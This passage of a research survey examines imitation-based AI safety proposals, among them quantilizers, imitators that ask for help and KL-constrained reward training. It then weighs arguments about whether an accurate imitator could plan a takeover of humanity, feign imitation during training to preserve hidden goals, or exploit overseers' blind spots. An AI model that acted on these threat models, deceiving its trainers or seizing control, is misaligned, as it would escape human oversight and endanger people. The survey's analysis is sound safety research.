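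Christiano has said the objection applies mainly to copying a person who has AI assistants, since a single system may be unable to match what they do together. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests a remedy in which another system learns to tell the human from the learner. If the learner can't pass as human, the human changes her method until the system can't tell them apart. In the blocks example, she would slow down to 10 seconds, which the robot can copy. This requires a method both of them can carry out, and a person willing to work in a way that doesn't suit her.

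### Picking from her better actions

A perfect copy of the researcher gives answers only as good as hers. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do better without allowing unlimited optimisation. A *quantilizer*, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, is a compromise between a human and a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. It works as follows:

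1. Learn a *base distribution*, D(a), which gives the probability that the person takes each action a.
2. Rank the actions by a score, such as how useful each answer seems.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Choose among them at random, in proportion to D(a).

With q = 1 the system copies her. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches the best-scoring thing she might ever do.

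The procedure limits harms that the score leaves out. The actions kept in step 3 have a total probability of q, so step 4 divides each probability by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. (An action on the borderline gets only part of its share.) So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

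Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the person's. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as she would. If she would take a disastrous action one time in a million, it does so at most one time in ten thousand.

The method doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful or why, so it avoids much of the difficulty of inferring preferences. A comment on *Explained Simply* summarises Taylor's proof that no other strategy does better if all we know is that the person's average harm is limited. However, the inequality also applies to good actions. If the researcher would have a certain brilliant idea one time in a million, the quantilizer has it at most one time in ten thousand.

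The same comment recommends drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best, which is simpler and almost as good. An action can be chosen only if the machine draws it, so its probability is at most N times its probability in the base distribution. Drawing 100 actions therefore gives the same limit as q = 0.01. For very small q, drawing enough actions becomes impractical, and a machine would have to search for rare ones instead. In a reply published by the research organisation Forethought, a researcher says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

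### When the base distribution is wrong

The derivation uses whatever base distribution the machine has learned. If that distribution overstates how often the person takes a dangerous action, the limit rises with the error. Suppose the person takes such an action one time in a million, and it scores highly.

| Probability in the learned distribution | Highest probability under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
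|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (correct) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | Certain |

Ordinary accuracy tests would hardly detect the error in the third row, because giving the action a probability of 1 in 1,000 worsens the average log loss by only about 0.001 per choice. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, we would need about 3 million recorded choices in which the person could have taken the action and didn't. For a situation that has never arisen, we have no such records, so the estimate depends entirely on how the model generalises.

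A quantilizer can fail even with a perfect base distribution if the score omits large benefits as well as harms. Suppose half the researcher's usual answers do unmeasured good worth 100, and the other half do unmeasured harm worth 100. If the best-scoring answers all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer does harm worth 100 every time, even though her usual answers average zero. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the person keeps any guarantee.

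Carey also tested quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, the score measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, while the real aim was to stay up and move forward. Systems trained to maximise the scores got high scores but did badly at the real tasks, and the quantilizers did better than them in all three. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory provided a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, a pinball game in which the quantilizer did worse than imitation. Carey points out that the systems had only a sample of people's behaviour and that the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, problems that real systems would also have.

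### Keystrokes, plans or thoughts

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice, so the protection it gives depends on what counts as one choice. If the base distribution covers the researcher's individual keystrokes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise the probability of each one a hundredfold. For a sequence of two keystrokes the factor can reach 100 × 100, and for ten it can reach 10²⁰. Any key that she would press next with a probability of at least 1% can become certain, so the machine could type a harmful program made up entirely of such keystrokes.

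Text is dangerous mainly because of how its parts combine. The problem would disappear if each keystroke did its own harm regardless of the others, because the harms would then add up, and 100 times the harm per keystroke would still be 100 times the harm overall.

The factor of 100 applies to each answer if the base distribution covers whole answers, and only once per project if it covers the entire project plan. Selecting a whole plan gives much better protection, but the machine gains less because it selects only once. If the quality of her plans follows a bell curve, the best 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above her mean. Such a plan would be very good for her, but probably wouldn't surpass everything people can do. The probabilities of whole plans are also harder to estimate, because each plan occurs at most once in the machine's data, whereas the data may include millions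 of keystrokes.

A base distribution over thoughts would let the machine select at each step of her reasoning, which might help most with new ideas. But it would also multiply the factors again, and her log records none of her thoughts. A quantilizer over finished answers doesn't need to learn her thoughts, but it limits only what the machine types, not the computation it uses to choose the answer.

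### Her actions, the machine's judgement

Kosoy defended a design of this kind in the exchange with Byrnes. In *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*, the AI observes what its user does through one channel, such as a keyboard, and she reports how well things are going through another. The AI learns to predict both. It then uses its own understanding of the world to estimate which of the things she might do would lead to good reports, and quantilizes among them.

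The name refers to a doctor's duty to do no harm. The intended guarantee is that the user wouldn't expect the AI to make things worse than if she had handled them herself. The AI could still do much better than she would by foreseeing consequences she would miss. For example, the researcher might consider five experiments and choose the wrong one, while the AI picks the one that will work.

This design needs much less than a full account of her preferences, but it does need an accurate base distribution for new situations and reports that reflect what she cares about. She can report only on what she notices. Suppose one in a thousand of the drafts she might write contains an error she wouldn't spot that makes her results look better than they are. Those drafts will lead to good reports, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose one up to 10% of the time. The base distribution only limits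 how far the AI can exploit her blind spots.

Kosoy also acknowledged that, while searching for a good action, the AI might run a program that affects the world through the computer itself, without ever sending an answer. Possible remedies include running the search in encrypted form, which is slow, or having the AI avoid computations whose side effects it can predict. Kosoy considered the danger serious and thought it needed more work.

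Nobody knows a practical algorithm that provides the intended guarantee, and Byrnes doubted that one as capable as a person could exist. Kosoy argued that human brains and deep learning are evidence that one could, because both learn such a wide range of things that there is probably a fairly simple mathematical description of what they learn well. Brains and deep learning show that powerful general learning is possible, but nobody had proved what either would do, so they are weaker evidence that anyone can prove such a system safe.

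### Asking when the models disagree

An imitator can also respond to its own uncertainty by asking for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that never finishes training. At each step it does the following:

1. It weighs many models of the demonstrator's policy by how well they predicted her past actions.
2. It keeps the models it takes seriously. A model stays if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
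3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It acts according to these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one model assigns probability 0.73 to the researcher checking her draft and 0.27 to her sending it, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it checks half the time, sends 27% of the time and asks her the remaining 23%. If any serious model assigns zero probability to her publishing the draft, the imitator never publishes it without asking.

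This rule limits how much more likely the imitator is than the demonstrator to take any given action. Let θ be the probability of asking, and suppose that the true policy π is among the serious models. The lowest probability these models give to an action a can't exceed π(a). Asking adds θπ(a), since the demonstrator then chooses as she normally would. So the total probability of a is at most (1 + θ)π(a), which is never more than twice her own. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could multiply her probability by 100. The factors of 1 + θ still compound over many steps, but each gets closer to 1 as the imitator asks less often.

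Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the imitator asking the demonstrator shrinks towards zero, and that the imitator comes to act as the demonstrator does. Their theory is meant for a learner that can't start over after a mistake, such as crashing its only car, whereas earlier theory covered only tasks that restart. They illustrate it with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models and ran for 32,768 steps, and a client needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of them. Over 20 runs, it asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client quit.

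The general guarantees are far weaker than this result. The proof limits the sum of θ³ over all steps to

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight the imitator gave the true policy at the start. In the restaurant example, if all the models began with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That says nothing about a run of 32,768 steps. A companion theorem, which limits the chance of any event that would be unlikely under the demonstrator, is equally weak in practice. For the restaurants, it says nothing unless her own chance is less than 1 in a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits. The theorem is still notable because it doesn't assume any limit on how bad an event can be.

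The guarantees also require that the true policy be among the models and that α be well below w. With α that small in the restaurant example, the probability that the true policy drops out of the serious models would be at most about 1 in 190 million. For a real person, nobody knows w, and no set of models is likely to contain her exact policy. Cohen and colleagues call these the main weaknesses of their results.

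Their strongest theorems also assume that the demonstrator acts the same way whether she or the imitator took the earlier actions, which may fail when her thinking is hidden. If the imitator types half an answer and then asks the researcher to continue, she hasn't done the ten minutes of thinking that would have led her to write that half. She has to work out what the imitator was trying to do, and may well continue differently. Asking for whole answers would help, but would take more of her time per question.

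### Staying close to an imitator

Many developers of language models use imitation as a restraint. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original predictor. The penalty is usually based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence, in bits, the new system's actions give on average that they came from the new system rather than the predictor. If the system always takes an action the predictor gives probability p, the divergence is log₂(1/p) bits, or about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand.

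*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this may fail because a system can be close to a good imitator of a person without being close to the person. Suppose a researcher would never delete her colleague's files, but an imitator of her gives it a chance of one in a thousand. A system that deletes them that often has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the researcher, because she would never do it.

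Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable policy and favours those with short programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of the year 2030.
2. For every model of the person, there is another that behaves identically until 2030 and then does whatever earns nearly the most reward.
3. The second program is longer by only a fixed number of bits, Δ. This covers a description of the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a small amount of code for the search.
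4. The imitator therefore starts by giving the second model at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Before 2030 the two make the same predictions, so no data can change this ratio.
5. A system that seeks nearly maximal reward after 2030 thus has a divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, over its whole lifetime.

If Δ is 50 bits, the imitator acting alone would switch to reward-seeking with a probability of perhaps one in 10¹⁵, which hardly matters. The danger comes from adding a second system that looks for ways to earn reward. If designers allow it an average divergence of 0.001 bits per keystroke, that adds up to 50 bits over 50,000 keystrokes. The system can behave exactly like the imitator until the new event occurs, then use all 50 bits to switch to reward-seeking.

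More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A quantilizer that makes a single choice for its whole lifetime is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. With q = 0.01, its divergence from the base distribution is at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. If the learned distribution gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer causes it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. A system limited only to a divergence of 6.6 bits could cause it about 38% of the time, because KL divergence is an average and allows a large departure on one action if the rest stay close. But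 the quantilizer also fails if q is small enough, and with q at one in a million it could be certain to cause the disaster.

The theorem matters in practice only if nearly maximal reward comes from unsafe behaviour and the system is capable enough to find that behaviour. Real language models are also not ideal imitators. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a language model, Mixtral, to earn reward while staying close to its original predictions. The original model did not readily rule out simple behaviours, and the trained system exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the idea that a reward-seeking system will exploit an imitator's uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether the most dangerous strategies are simple enough for the theorem to apply.

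They propose using the imitator that asks for help as the restraint instead, a principle they call "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If one serious model of the researcher assigns zero probability to her deleting the files, this imitator does too, and any system that might delete them has an infinite divergence from it. In an unprecedented situation the serious models' predictions will tend to differ, so the system has to ask her. The proposal still requires that her true policy be among the models, and nobody has tested it, because the calculation is too large to run without approximation. It would also rule out some good plans, such as a cure for malaria that a person might welcome even though it involved steps she would never have taken herself.

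### Using people's sense of what is plausible

The researcher cannot use any of these methods to find out whether her new experiment will succeed. A machine that has learned from the results of every similar experiment might be able to predict the outcome well, but developers can train it to answer honestly only on questions that people can check. On other questions, it may give the answer a person would give, even if it has learned a better one. *Imitative generalisation*, based on an idea of Christiano's, is meant to let people use what the machine has learned. It imitates how people judge explanations and uses the machine to search for the one they would judge best.

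*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. People have a set of photos with the correct breeds, in which every husky stands on snow. They want to label a new set in which some huskies stand on grass, but they don't know the breeds. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean a husky, which works perfectly on the first set and fails on the second. The proposed method has four steps:

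1. People rate how plausible various written instructions z are, before seeing any labels. They also rate how likely a given label is for a photo if the instructions are right. Models learn to imitate both kinds of rating.
2. A search finds the instructions z* that maximise log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where y is the correct label for photo x and the sum covers the first set.
3. As the search moves on to new instructions, people rate those too, so that the models stay accurate.
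4. People use z* to label some of the new photos, and another model learns to imitate them on the rest.

Suppose people consider it 1,000 times more plausible that "husky" means a fluffy, wolf-like dog than that it means a photo with a white lower half. Both explanations fit the first set of photos equally well, so the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1 and the search picks the dog explanation. The inductive bias missing from the data comes from people, while the machine searches through more evidence than they could read. For the researcher, z might be a theory of how experiments like hers turn out, and she would use the best theory to predict the result herself.

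If the models imitate the ratings perfectly and the search considers every z, the method approximates what a person would conclude after updating correctly on all the data. The approximation would be exact if z* could represent a full range of weighted hypotheses. The method does not need to infer anyone's hidden thoughts, since people give their judgements directly. But people find it hard to state probabilities, so in practice they would compare pairs of explanations, and turning those comparisons into probabilities again requires a model of how people choose.

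The larger difficulty is finding a form for z that contains what a network knows and people can understand. Text may be hopelessly long for some kinds of knowledge, such as how proteins fold. One alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People would then have to judge whether the notes are true, because otherwise the search could label a snow detector as a husky detector. A thorough search might also find a false explanation that people find plausible. Rating new explanations as they appear helps the models predict what people will think of them, but those ratings can still be wrong. The proposal's own description presents it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

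### Taking advice, then copying the result

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who developed the idea with Abram Demski, proposed increasing an AI's intelligence in small steps while keeping a person's values. The plan repeats a cycle:

1. Start with a *principal* whose values people endorse, such as a careful human.
2. Build an advisor that is slightly smarter than the principal.
3. Let the principal consult it under strict rules, designed so that using its advice does no harm on average, even if the advisor is hostile.
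4. Record what the principal does with this help, and train an imitator on the record.
5. Make the imitator the new principal, and build a smarter advisor for it.

Wyeth illustrates the rules with a gamble. The principal can take $6, or draw one of ten numbers at random and win $10 if that number has a hidden property. Finding out whether a number has it is very hard, but checking the advisor's proof is easy. If the advisor proves that seven numbers win, the gamble is worth at least $7, so the principal should take it. If it proves this for only five, the principal should take the $6, because a hostile advisor might have kept quiet about the losing numbers and the gamble may be worth just $5.

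The principal can be less suspicious if it knows the advisor's limits. Suppose the other five numbers are too hard even for the advisor, and each has an even chance of winning. The advisor can't have chosen them to mislead, so the gamble is worth $5 + $2.50 = $7.50. This is why the plan needs an advisor that is only slightly smarter than the principal. In the strictest version, the advisor can only prove or fail to prove statements that the principal chooses, and a program checks the proofs, so the principal never reads them.

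Most useful advice about the real world isn't a mathematical proof, and rules that would make less formal advice safe don't yet exist. The plan also needs a copy that does more than reproduce the principal's usual answers. It must be as careful as the principal about when to refuse advice, including advice from advisors smarter than any in the record. Errors can accumulate over the cycles. If each copy had a 1% chance of losing that caution, ten cycles would bring the risk to almost 10%. Byrnes objected that a copy would also lack a person's ability to keep learning.

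Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everything was done right, and later doubted that the plan could work in its current form. A language model can do a vast amount of calculation during training and store the results, so limiting how long it computes before answering doesn't reliably limit what it can work out. The principal would then have no sound basis for deciding which facts a hostile advisor couldn't have known.

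## Whether an accurate imitator would be safe

Proposals that copy people, select from what they might do or ask them for help all assume that a close imitation of a person won't be much more dangerous than the person. Cohen and Hutter defend this assumption for the worst outcome, human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
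3. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell apart from a person.
4. A highly advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

They conclude that such an imitator very probably wouldn't wipe out humanity in this way, and that anyone who thinks otherwise needs an unusually careful argument. This conclusion doesn't rule out lesser harms, since a perfect copy of a person who would commit fraud will also commit fraud.

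### Ability and willingness

When Cohen and Hutter's paper first circulated in 2024, Matthew Barnett objected online that people may have failed to take control of humanity only because they couldn't, and that we have no data on what someone with that ability would do. Vasco Grilo replied that most people have little use for so much power. Grilo argued that someone with $10 million would rather invest it than take big risks to reach $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett thought many people would take the $10 trillion without others' consent if they could, and would have been surprised if the share were below 10%. Barnett still expects imitators to be safe, but mainly because they won't be powerful enough to take over.

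The first premise gives some reason to think a single copy of the researcher working at her own speed would be safe, since whatever has stopped every human so far would probably stop her copy too. It gives much less reason to think a million copies working a hundred times faster would be safe, because no person has ever been in that position. The argument then depends on the second premise, which is plausible but untested.

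Safety also depends on whom the machine imitates. Geoffrey Miller pointed out in the same discussion that some people want humanity, or a large part of it, to die. If one writer in 10,000 felt this way, and developers ran a million copies of writers picked at random, about a hundred would share that wish. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing carefully whom to copy.

### Accurate in which situations

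Suppose a copy of the researcher is exactly as likely as she is to take each possible action in every situation, including ones she has never met. Then it is exactly as likely to take control and let humanity die as she would be in its place. This follows from the definition of a perfect copy and requires no assumptions about machine learning.

A trained system has only been shown to match the researcher in the situations on record. The fourth premise assumes that an advanced learner will be accurate in other situations too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a reason to doubt this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that when an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, but nothing corrects a goal that fits every test case and goes wrong in other cases. This contrast is weaker for an imitator, because its predictions of what the researcher would do can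 also fail and be corrected. But the correction comes only after she has faced the new situation, which is too late if the machine faces it first.

A system that accurately predicts the record may still not accurately imitate the person. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects that a system trained on examples of someone trying to be nice would eventually learn to imitate the physical process that produced the examples, rather than a general habit of niceness. For the researcher's log, that process would include anyone who took control of her keyboard.

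*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that even a good imitator may give some probability to actions the researcher would never take. But scattered errors would hardly ever add up to a takeover, which requires a long series of well-chosen actions. If a plan needed 1,000 particular keystrokes, and each had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of typing the whole plan would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. A single mistake can change everything that happens afterwards, as Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on imitators that ask for help, but the new course of events would rarely amount to a plan for taking over the world. A serious objection therefore has to explain why an imitator's errors would all serve the same end. Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject do this by describing a part of the imitator that makes its own plans.

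### Choosing what to think about

To predict what the researcher will type after her ten-minute gap, a machine may have to think too. It could work through her calculation or compare the question with ones she has answered before. Both take computing time, so some part of the machine has to choose between them, much as she had to choose what to think about.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about a different kind of system in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). The essay argues that even an AI built only to answer questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to imitators and call the result the attention-director argument:

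1. An imitator predicts what action a person would take.
2. Very accurate prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and what to think.
3. These choices have to serve a goal, which is to make the prediction accurate.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve by first gaining complete control over humanity and using all available resources.
5. The part of the imitator that makes the choices will recognise this and take control.

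Cohen and Hutter answer that the fourth premise is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas an imitator has to make its next prediction almost at once. Their main reply concerns how the chooser, the part that makes the choices, would model the effects of those choices. They compare two possible models. In the narrow model, a choice affects only the calculation in progress, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. In the wide model, a choice changes the state of a physical computer on Earth and may affect the outside world through it.

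Both models fit the chooser's whole history, because engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't disturb anything outside it. The chooser has therefore never seen a choice affect the world before the prediction was finished. A calculation might in principle have such an effect by making the hardware misbehave, but until that had happened once, the chooser would have no reason to try it. Cohen and Hutter argue that the narrow model is much simpler, so the chooser will rely on it.

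Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model adds complexity even if a machine that predicts people must already know a great deal about Earth, including its computers. A description of Earth, they say, includes what the machine actually does but not what would follow if it did something else. To compare its options, the chooser would have to locate one particular computer in its picture of Earth and work out what would change if that computer's memory held different values. Knowing physics, however thoroughly, does not provide this extra link between options and memory.

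The attention-director argument has a problem even without this reply, because a rule for choosing thoughts can have very limited aims. The rules that Hay and colleagues analysed only weigh how much a step of thought would improve a decision against the resources it uses. The chooser would also gain little from more ambitious plans. Suppose it gave the wide model a probability of one in a million. Controlling the Earth could at most make the next prediction perfect, so the expected benefit would be at most a millionth of that improvement. Thinking a little more about the researcher would almost certainly help more.

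Cohen and Hutter's reply is weaker when a copy acts while it is still learning, as it does under DAgger. Its outputs then influence the situations it meets later, an effect the narrow model leaves out. If the chooser's goal were accuracy over many predictions instead of just the current one, the chooser could benefit from making people easier to predict. Training on a fixed record doesn't reward this, because the machine's predictions can't change what the researcher typed next.

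### Perfect planning as a simpler explanation

A full description of how the researcher plans would have to include how far she looks ahead, when she gets tired and which options she forgets. A description of a perfect planner needs none of this. Cohen and Hutter draw another argument from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by the machine learning researcher David Krueger, and state it as follows:

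1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point, the simplest description of some recorded human actions will be that they achieve X in the best possible way.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue X in the best possible way instead of the human way.
4. The best possible way typically involves gaining complete control over humanity.

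They reject the second and third premises. Nobody has ever pursued a goal in the extreme sense the fourth premise requires. A person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that first takes over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. The argument seems plausible only if "the best possible way" changes meaning, from good, sensible work in the record to world domination when the imitator acts. A predictor also has to fit the whole record, and a model in which people act like people almost everywhere but plan perfectly in a few special situations would be more complicated than one in which they always act like people.

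This answers the argument as Cohen and Hutter state it, but Krueger's own version is more modest and harder to dismiss. Krueger expects an imitator to approximate a person's planning well but get some detail wrong. For example, the person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or value any outcome only up to some limit, and the imitator may learn her way of planning without the limit.

Suppose the researcher never plans more than five years ahead, and every decision in her log concerns work that takes a few weeks. A planner with the limit and one without it could fit the log equally well. If leaving out the limit shortens the program by 10 bits, the unlimited planner starts out about 1,000 times more likely, and more data of the same kind won't change this. Adding the limit doesn't improve the fit, so this case isn't covered by Cohen and Hutter's argument that an advanced learner will make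 a small change to an explanation if it would then fit better.

The advantage disappears quickly if the limit affects what people do. Suppose that whenever the limit matters, the model that includes it gives the person's actual choice 1.1 times the probability that the other model does. It then catches up after 73 such choices. A large record of human behaviour includes many people who spend instead of saving or give up on long projects, so a learner could probably detect most limits on planning. The hardest to detect would be those that affect behaviour only when someone has enormous power. A person who would be content with a comfortable income and one who would always want more may behave alike while both are poor.

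An imitator that missed such a limit would not necessarily try to seize power. Krueger is unsure how important the problem is, and suggests that the mistakes may be fairly harmless or that designers could exclude models capable of planning. But excluding those models would make it harder to imitate people who plan.

### A planner inside the imitator

In 2023 Yudkowsky made a shorter argument, which Cohen and Hutter call the rational-subroutine argument. He argued that if a system can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, some part of the system can do that planning. That part will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and will therefore do so.

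The first step is hard to deny for an imitator that copes with new problems. If a researcher needs approval for an unusual experiment, a machine that predicts her emails accurately may have to work out how she could get it. But a planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and a way to predict their effects, and it only returns a plan. Cohen and Hutter imagine a planner that works out which emails and payments would get computers manufactured, but the computers would be made only if something then sent the emails and made the payments. In an imitator, the plan is an intermediate result that helps predict what a person will do next.

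If the available actions were changes to the planning machine's own memory, writing down a plan would also carry it out. But the people in the record don't plan with such actions, so simulating their planning gives the machine no reason to consider them. Cohen and Hutter add that an imitator needs to plan only as humans do, which is fairly well and a little lazily, without trying to use every resource in the universe.

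Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain why the planner would have goals of its own when the machine is using it to simulate someone pursuing hers. However, Cohen and Hutter's reply works better for a machine that only predicts than for one that acts. Designers who want an imitator to do the researcher's work will connect it to her email, and its plans will then take effect. The reply still gives a reason to expect plans that she might have made herself, but whether the machine produces them depends on how accurately it has learned her goals and limits.

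### Planning that produces the imitation

Another reason Yudkowsky expects a separate planner is that most human thinking is never recorded. *AGI Ruin* argues that words capture only the surface of thought, so a system trained on them could become powerful only if it contained "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", and it would then no longer work by imitating human thought. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) adds that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if a system that mastered it thought as humans do.

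An imitator doesn't have to think like a person for Cohen and Hutter's argument to work, because their premises concern only its behaviour. But the way it thinks may affect how it behaves in new situations. Christiano distinguishes two ways in which an *optimiser*, a process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, could be involved:

- The optimiser may result from the imitation. The machine reproduces the researcher's thinking, which includes planning, so it plans towards her goals.
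- The optimiser may produce the imitation. The machine searches for ways to predict or copy her, much as a spy studies someone in order to impersonate them.

In the second case, the machine imitates her because doing so serves some goal of its own. If that goal is to imitate her accurately, there may be no problem. If it is some other goal that happened to require good imitation during training, the machine may stop imitating her when doing so no longer serves that goal.

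Christiano expects most real systems to mix the two, and thinks the important question is whether AI becomes superhuman before a dangerous optimiser of the second kind appears. The language models available when he drew the distinction seemed to be mainly of the first kind, because it was much easier to get them to solve a problem by imitating a person solving it than by setting up a text that they could predict only by solving the problem themselves. He counts each stronger model that works this way as weak evidence that the shift to the second kind will come later.

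In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms society. Developers can also use methods between copying each step of someone's reasoning and rewarding only the final result. Even if language is a very poor record of thought, an AI might learn a lot about how to think by predicting language, because it gets feedback on each prediction so quickly.

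There are theoretical reasons to expect the second kind eventually. A human brain is complicated, so a program that describes one directly must be long. A shorter program might start from general knowledge, such as how brains evolved, and infer how people think. A learner that favours short programs would choose the shorter one. That program would have to reason very well, and on some theories of rationality good reasoning can't be fully separated from pursuing goals.

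The opposing argument is that the shorter program might need far more computation per prediction than a neural network can perform. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether training favours short programs or fast ones, and partly on whether very good predictors must have goals, which is unproven.

Cohen and Hutter also respond to another argument, based on a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. It describes an optimiser that imitates people during training so that training leaves its goals unchanged, then pursues those goals once people start using the system. They reply that training gives the optimiser no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment to the network, and that training would tend to replace the optimiser with something simpler that always approves the imitation. They are less sure about the replacement, because it depends on the network's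 design.

The last two arguments Cohen and Hutter answer are about a predictor that is mistaken about where its data come from. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might attribute its data to intelligent beings who reproduce human behaviour until a well-timed "mistake" gives them influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that an explanation without the beings is simpler. The other argument, from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, is that an imitator might conclude that it is writing a story about an AI taking over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful imitation of the story wouldn't contain a plan that worked.

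### Why current assistants are a poor test

Today's AI assistants don't test Cohen and Hutter's argument directly, because developers also train them for reward, as Cohen and colleagues point out. That training may be why an assistant breaks a rule to get a higher score or refuses to help with a crime, so neither behaviour is much evidence for or against the safety of imitators.

Cohen and Hutter consider agents that plan for long-term reward dangerous. They argue that governments will need to restrict the spread of such agents, and should be able to do so without placing the same burdens on imitators. Governments would then need a way to classify systems that learn first by imitation and then from reward. By Cohen and Hutter's reasoning, an assistant trained this way doesn't qualify as safe merely because it began as an imitator.

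A language model that has had only the first stage of training is a better test, but it imitates the huge number of people who wrote its training text instead of one carefully chosen person. If some of that text came from AI assistants, the model also learns to imitate systems that were trained for reward. And if it has never had a realistic opportunity to take control of humanity, the fact that it hasn't done so is very weak evidence that it is safe, for the same reason Barnett gave about people.

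An experimenter could compare two copies of a model trained to imitate people, one of which has had further training for reward. Both would get long tasks in which taking more access or money than allowed would help. If imitation is as safe as Cohen and Hutter think, the copy without the extra training should do this about as often as the people it imitates. Comparing it with people would be easiest for small offences, such as using a colleague's password, because people commit them often enough for researchers to measure the rate.

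## Whether a person's way of learning can be imitated

A copy that matches the researcher perfectly today may be a poor copy of her in six months. If she spends those months learning a new field, she will be able to answer questions she can't answer now, but a copy that stopped changing on the first day still won't. Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitators assumes that they imitate people well, so it matters how long an imitation can stay good.

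Copying her as she is today means learning her present policy, π(a | s), while copying how she would change means learning π(a | s, h), where h is everything she has seen, done and thought since. The second is still a policy, so in principle the same kind of training could produce it. But over six months h includes a great deal of *continual learning* (lasting gains in knowledge and skill that she makes while she works), and most of it does not appear in her log.

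### A frozen copy of a learner

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that imitation can't capture continual learning even when every move the learner makes is on record. The example uses a deep Q network, a type of program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. It starts out playing the game Breakout at random and improves over a million steps. Meanwhile a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trains to predict its moves. Engineers then freeze the transformer's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and let it play on alone. The Q network would have kept improving. Byrnes expects that the transformer won't go on to play much better than anything it saw, for these reasons:

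1. The Q network improves by changing its weights, and over millions of steps each change builds on earlier ones.
2. The frozen transformer can't change its weights. It has only its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs, with which to imitate the effect of all those changes.
3. In practice, the only way to find out what millions of learning steps lead to is to carry them out.
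4. A transformer won't carry them out, because it would have to contain a complete second learning algorithm, and training has no practical way to put one there.
5. If engineers write the second algorithm into the system themselves, the system improves by running that algorithm and not by imitation.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would succeed. Its hypotheses would include every explanation a computer program can express, including the Q network with its learning rule, so its predictions would converge on what the network does next. Training a real transformer can converge only on the transformer that comes closest to the network's behaviour. Byrnes also accepts that a frozen model can imitate a small number of learning steps, and so might match what people work out in a minute.

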